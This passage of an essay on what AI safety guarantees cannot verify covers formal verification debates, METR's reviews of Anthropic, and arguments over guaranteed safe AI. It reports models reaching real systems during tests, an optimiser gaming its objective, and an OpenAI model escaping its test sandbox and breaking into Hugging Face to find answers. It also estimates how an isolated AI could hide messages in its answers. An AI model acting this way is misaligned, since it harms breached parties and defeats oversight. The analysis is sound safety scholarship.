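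METR had much more access when it assessed another section of the report, on the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but outsiders can't see it to check.

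Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can also expose flaws before the review begins. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models reached real systems during tests, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed. These transcripts contained a fourth case, from January.

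## Which premises cannot be verified

A team's safety claim will still depend on premises that nobody has shown to be true, even if the team rechecks its proof with several proof checkers, tests its models on millions of inputs, monitors its sensors and pays for a thorough review. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about which premises these are and how much they matter.

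### Smith on models and the world

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which the designers hadn't anticipated. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York.

Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the station's software correct would not have prevented the alarm, for reasons that apply to any computer system.

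1. A program works with a model of the world, and a model has to leave things out to be usable.
2. Engineers write the specification in terms of the same model.
3. A proof shows that the program and the specification, two formal descriptions, are compatible.
4. The program's actions affect the real world, including the parts that the model leaves out.
5. The proof therefore can't show that those actions will have the effects people want.

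The model behind the missile-warning system at Thule left out the moon, so no specification written in its terms could have included it. A simulation wouldn't have exposed the omission, because its programmers would have built it from the same model. Smith wants computer scientists to say that proving a program meets its specification shows "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

Smith's argument is hard to dispute, but the further claim that no theory exists of how models relate to the world is less true now than in 1985. Conformance testing gives a precise meaning to the claim that a model covers a machine's behaviour, and repeated trials put a limit on how often the model fails. These methods rely on measurement, so they are compatible with Smith's argument. Smith accepts that long real-world use can show a program to be reliable. The Thule system was new in October 1960, and a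 month's trial before anyone relied on it would probably have exposed the problem with the moon.

### Fetzer's claim and the replies

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher Fetzer argued that people can verify an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure, but they cannot verify a program this way because it has physical effects when a computer runs it. He concluded that a completely reliable way of guaranteeing what programs do was "not even a theoretical possibility".

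One of Fetzer's targets was the 1969 claim by Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, that all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" can, in principle, be deduced from its text. Barwise quoted Hoare's sentence without those four words in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 account of the dispute. When a reader pointed out the omission, Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either a physical computer or a mathematical model of one. If Hoare meant the model, his claim was already conditional on that model, and Fetzer's argument doesn't apply to it.

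Ten researchers, including Ardis and Basili, responded angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article. They complained that the article attacked a goal nobody held, since the field didn't promise an absolute guarantee about physical machines, and that the same reasoning would condemn most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer replied by distinguishing absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to real machines but isn't conclusive.

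Other replies argued that the gap between proof and machine is small. Barwise describes one by William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, who considered an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. They argued that the physical gate is so close to the logical function that the difference hardly matters, and that anyone who denies the connection must also deny that mathematics can describe anything physical. This is a good defence of modelling, but people learn how closely the two match by measuring gates, and defective cores and row-hammer show that the match sometimes fails.

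Barwise himself replies that all applied mathematics has this gap and is useful anyway. If the world is continuous enough, premises that are nearly true lead to conclusions that are nearly true. For example, if the warehouse robot's brakes manage 1.99 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², it needs only 5 mm more to stop. In software, small errors often have larger effects. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Barwise's defence therefore works better for braking equations than for processor models, where one wrong bit can change everything that follows.

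Ladkin (2019) gives a shorter reply in *Fetzer*, a mailing-list post. If a specification is true whatever happens, a real program running on real hardware satisfies it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim that verifying a physical program is always impossible, but the proof provides no information about the machine.

Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether, and seL4's developers don't. Klein told Paulson that the developers still test the code they assume to be correct, the unverified configurations, the kernel's speed and the way it works with ordinary libraries. They even test verified code, to confirm that its interface is what they intended.

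Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, later reached a conclusion close to Smith's. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". Once both sides accept that a guarantee about a machine is conditional, they disagree only about whether it's worth having. The records of CompCert and seL4 suggest that it is, since testers have found almost all of the bugs outside the proved parts.

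### Why nobody can show that a list of assumptions is complete

Smith gives the example of a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its contents between 3 and 6 °C, use no more than 200 watts and cost less than $100 to make. A plastic bag that stayed cold would meet these terms, and so would a machine that weighed two tons or flung objects at anyone who opened the door. The contract also doesn't specify how the customer will use the refrigerator, so a customer who put a running toaster inside could complain that the temperature was wrong. The supplier could add a clause about toasters, but the contract would always leave out some other condition.

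A list of assumptions is complete if the system is safe in every real situation where all the listed assumptions are true. No number of safe runs can show that a list is complete. An accident that happens while all the listed assumptions are true shows that some assumptions are missing, but not how many.

Attempting a proof can expose a missing premise about something already in the model. If someone deletes the limit on braking delay from the robot's premises, the prover can no longer derive a stopping distance. A successful proof therefore has every premise it needs about the things in the model, but it can't show that the model omits something relevant, such as the moon.

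Engineers can estimate how many hazards they have missed with a method from wildlife surveys. Suppose one reviewer lists 20 hazards, and another, working separately, lists 15, of which 10 are also on the first list. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's hazards, so the second list probably contains about half of all the hazards. That suggests a total of about 30, of which the reviewers have found 25. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. It leaves out any hazard that would never have occurred to either of them.

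If the whole system makes 3,000 test stops without a collision, engineers can estimate an upper bound on its collision rate under the conditions tested. That bound covers all causes, including ones nobody has listed. But the trials don't show which causes the engineers left out of the proof, so they can't adjust it.

### Why neither gap can be certified closed

Krentsel and colleagues give several reasons why nobody in an open and changing world can certify that a specification fully matches what people want. People know much of what they want without being able to state it. Few would think to write down that a database must store the values it receives, and Krentsel and colleagues admit they didn't either. People also learn what they want by watching a system work. A manager may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an AI agent has processed its first refund of more than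 $1,000.

Recording people's verdicts on every possible situation would require a complete list of situations, which amounts to a perfect environment model. A program trained to predict people's verdicts wouldn't solve the problem, since two such programs could make the same predictions for every past case and different ones for the next.

The environment model is hard to verify for similar reasons. Some conditions, such as a widespread power cut, are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test. A more detailed description of the world would still be a model, and someone would have to check what it leaves out. The world also keeps changing, sometimes because of the system itself.

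These arguments show only that nobody can certify that the gaps are zero. The gaps may still be small, and a particular system may still be safe. People reasonably drive across bridges that nobody can certify against every possible event. The comparison is weaker for AI, though, because an AI system may search for whatever its designers left out.

### Systems that search for omissions

If one in a million possible programs gets a high score by exploiting a missing requirement, a person who writes ten programs has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one. An AI system that tries a million at random has a 63% chance, and it will keep the program because it scores well. Feedback from failed attempts can make the search much faster than random guessing. A program that exploits the omission can therefore become the most likely result of optimisation, even if the omission would be harmless in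 ordinary use.

Krentsel and colleagues describe an optimiser that was supposed to spread work evenly among a model's many specialised parts, called experts. It improved its score by sending no work to some experts, because the objective didn't require every expert to be used.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that the testers assumed was isolated. The model reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched packages for the environment. It then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. The testers hadn't stated that the model must find its answers inside the environment.

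These are selected examples, so they are weak evidence of how often such things happen, but they show why a low failure rate under random testing is poor evidence about a system that chooses its own inputs. Adding reviewers may not help much either, because reviewers who work from the same requirements and environment model can all miss the same omission. Krentsel and colleagues therefore want outside evidence, such as judgements by the people affected and observations of the system in use.

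### Closed settings

Some of these reasons don't apply when people can define the requirement exactly and limit the system's surroundings. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 255 and keeps the remainder after division by 256, so 200 and 100 should give 44. If this is all anyone wants, the specification captures it exactly. There are only 65,536 pairs of inputs, so the model can include them all.

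Both gaps are then closed, but only because Krentsel and colleagues define the adder's world by the rules of Boolean logic. A manufactured adder can overheat or have a defect, and testing all 65,536 pairs on it would show only that it worked during the test. Pure mathematics involves no physical object, so the model gap can disappear. The requirement gap can still remain, because someone may translate a conjecture into the wrong formal statement.

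Checking whether a specification matches what people intended is much easier when an authority has defined correct behaviour. The published ML-KEM standard does this for the arithmetic in libcrux, and an instruction-set manual does it for a processor. When someone optimises an existing program, the old version also shows how the new one should behave, but only the behaviour that is compared gets checked. If no test stores a 4 MB value, for example, nobody has checked whether the new version handles one. The old program may also have bugs.

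Closed settings make unforeseen conditions and change less likely but don't rule them out. If the warehouse robot works in a fenced area with a dry floor and no people, its safety proof no longer needs most of the difficult premises. Instead of predicting how people walk, the engineers have to make sure that the fence is intact and the gate is locked, which is much easier. But the robot's brakes still wear out, and a leaking roof can wet the floor.

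### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Critics of guaranteed safe AI think the important dangers lie outside any setting that people can close off. Their main examples come from proposals by Dalrymple and colleagues and from an earlier paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The earlier paper suggested DNA synthesizers that provably can't produce dangerous sequences.

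Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that no physical system has a proof of this kind today. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

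Living things are much harder to model than a landing. Dickson points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Good models would also need good data. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that level of detail would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson adds that even a correct proof about a DNA machine wouldn't show that a particular physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

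In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects to the overall design because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, and says that building a machine able to prove DNA safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

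Part of this criticism targets a stronger proposal than its supporters make. A comment published with Dickson's essay points out that the original idea was a machine that can't make certain pathogens, which is a much narrower requirement. Omohundro has since explained that the machine would check each order against a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board. Proving that it makes only approved sequences doesn't require a model of the human body. But biologists would still have to judge whether the approved sequences are harmless, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody had altered the machine.

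Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies more generally to both critics that a cautious world model has to be true but not exact, and can leave open whatever nobody knows. For example, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone, and nobody has to simulate a body. Cautious models usually reject some safe things, and this check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It would also miss harm by other routes, such as someone inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which Dickson mentions.

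This kind of caution doesn't seem to work for psychology. A model of human readers that is certain to be true must allow that almost any message could lead somebody to do something harmful, so a verifier using it would block nearly everything. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for areas such as electricity grids and supply chains.

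The critics' best argument follows from this concession. Hatfield-Dodds replied that supporters point to closed, well-understood domains when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but to the dangers of general AI systems when asked why guarantees matter. If guarantees are available only for domains like power grids and supply chains, they don't address the risks from an AI system that talks to people and acts freely on the internet.

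Supporters can answer that developers don't have to let a dangerous system talk to people. They could keep it isolated, give it formally stated problems and release only solutions that come with proofs. Ammann also wants a proof that each solution is the only correct one, so that the system can't hide a message in its choice of answer. The system could then only answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit per question. If each question instead had 1,000 acceptable answers, the choice could convey about 10 bits, and 1,000 questions would be enough for a hidden message of about 200 words. These restrictions would make a powerful system much safer to use if the isolation holds, but they would also rule out most of what people now use AI for, and competitors might not accept them.

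Runtime monitors are useful even when developers have a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor checks one of its conditions. Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a real guarantee would make monitors pointless is therefore a weaker one, although the word "guaranteed" is easy to misunderstand this way.

Events since 2024 have supported both sides in different areas. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought only superintelligent systems, if any, would provide major help against significant AI threats. That now looks too pessimistic for software security. By late 2026, AI agents had written proofs about 123 libraries, the xv6 kernel and the code behind Signal. Omohundro's argument for such proofs is also stronger now, because AI systems that are good at finding flaws will exploit software that still has them.

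The main results so far concern digital systems, where manuals and existing programs provide much of the model. There has been no comparable progress on models of bodies, minds or societies. ARIA says it turned to cybersecurity because AI was progressing rapidly, so the change isn't evidence that physical models failed. But it means one of the largest tests of guaranteed safe AI will be mostly in the area where critics had the fewest doubts.

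### What remains for each kind of premise

Barwise wrote that modelling a computer, or even the solar system, is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling the beliefs and desires of the computer's users. The table starts with the premises people can support best. For every premise listed, evidence can reduce doubt but not remove it.

| Premise | Best evidence available | What remains |
|---|---|---|
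| The logic is consistent and the proof checker is correct | long use of the logic; rechecking with independently written checkers | a bug that several checkers share |
| The processor behaves as its model says | official test suites; random programs run on both the model and real chips; tests for leaks | faults in individual chips; untested combinations; physical tampering |
| The physical environment stays within its model | recorded trials in conditions like those of real use; runtime monitors | conditions missing from the trials; later changes; things that no sensor measures |
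| Other people behave as assumed | cautious limits on how they can move; fences and locked gates; observation | decisions that no useful limit covers; changes in behaviour once people know the system |
| Adversaries can do only what the model allows | attacks by skilled testers; control over who can reach the machine | methods nobody has tried; attackers who aim for whatever the model omits |
| The specification matches human intent | examples labelled by people; statements that ought to follow from it; review by those affected | wishes nobody has stated; disagreement; people changing their minds |
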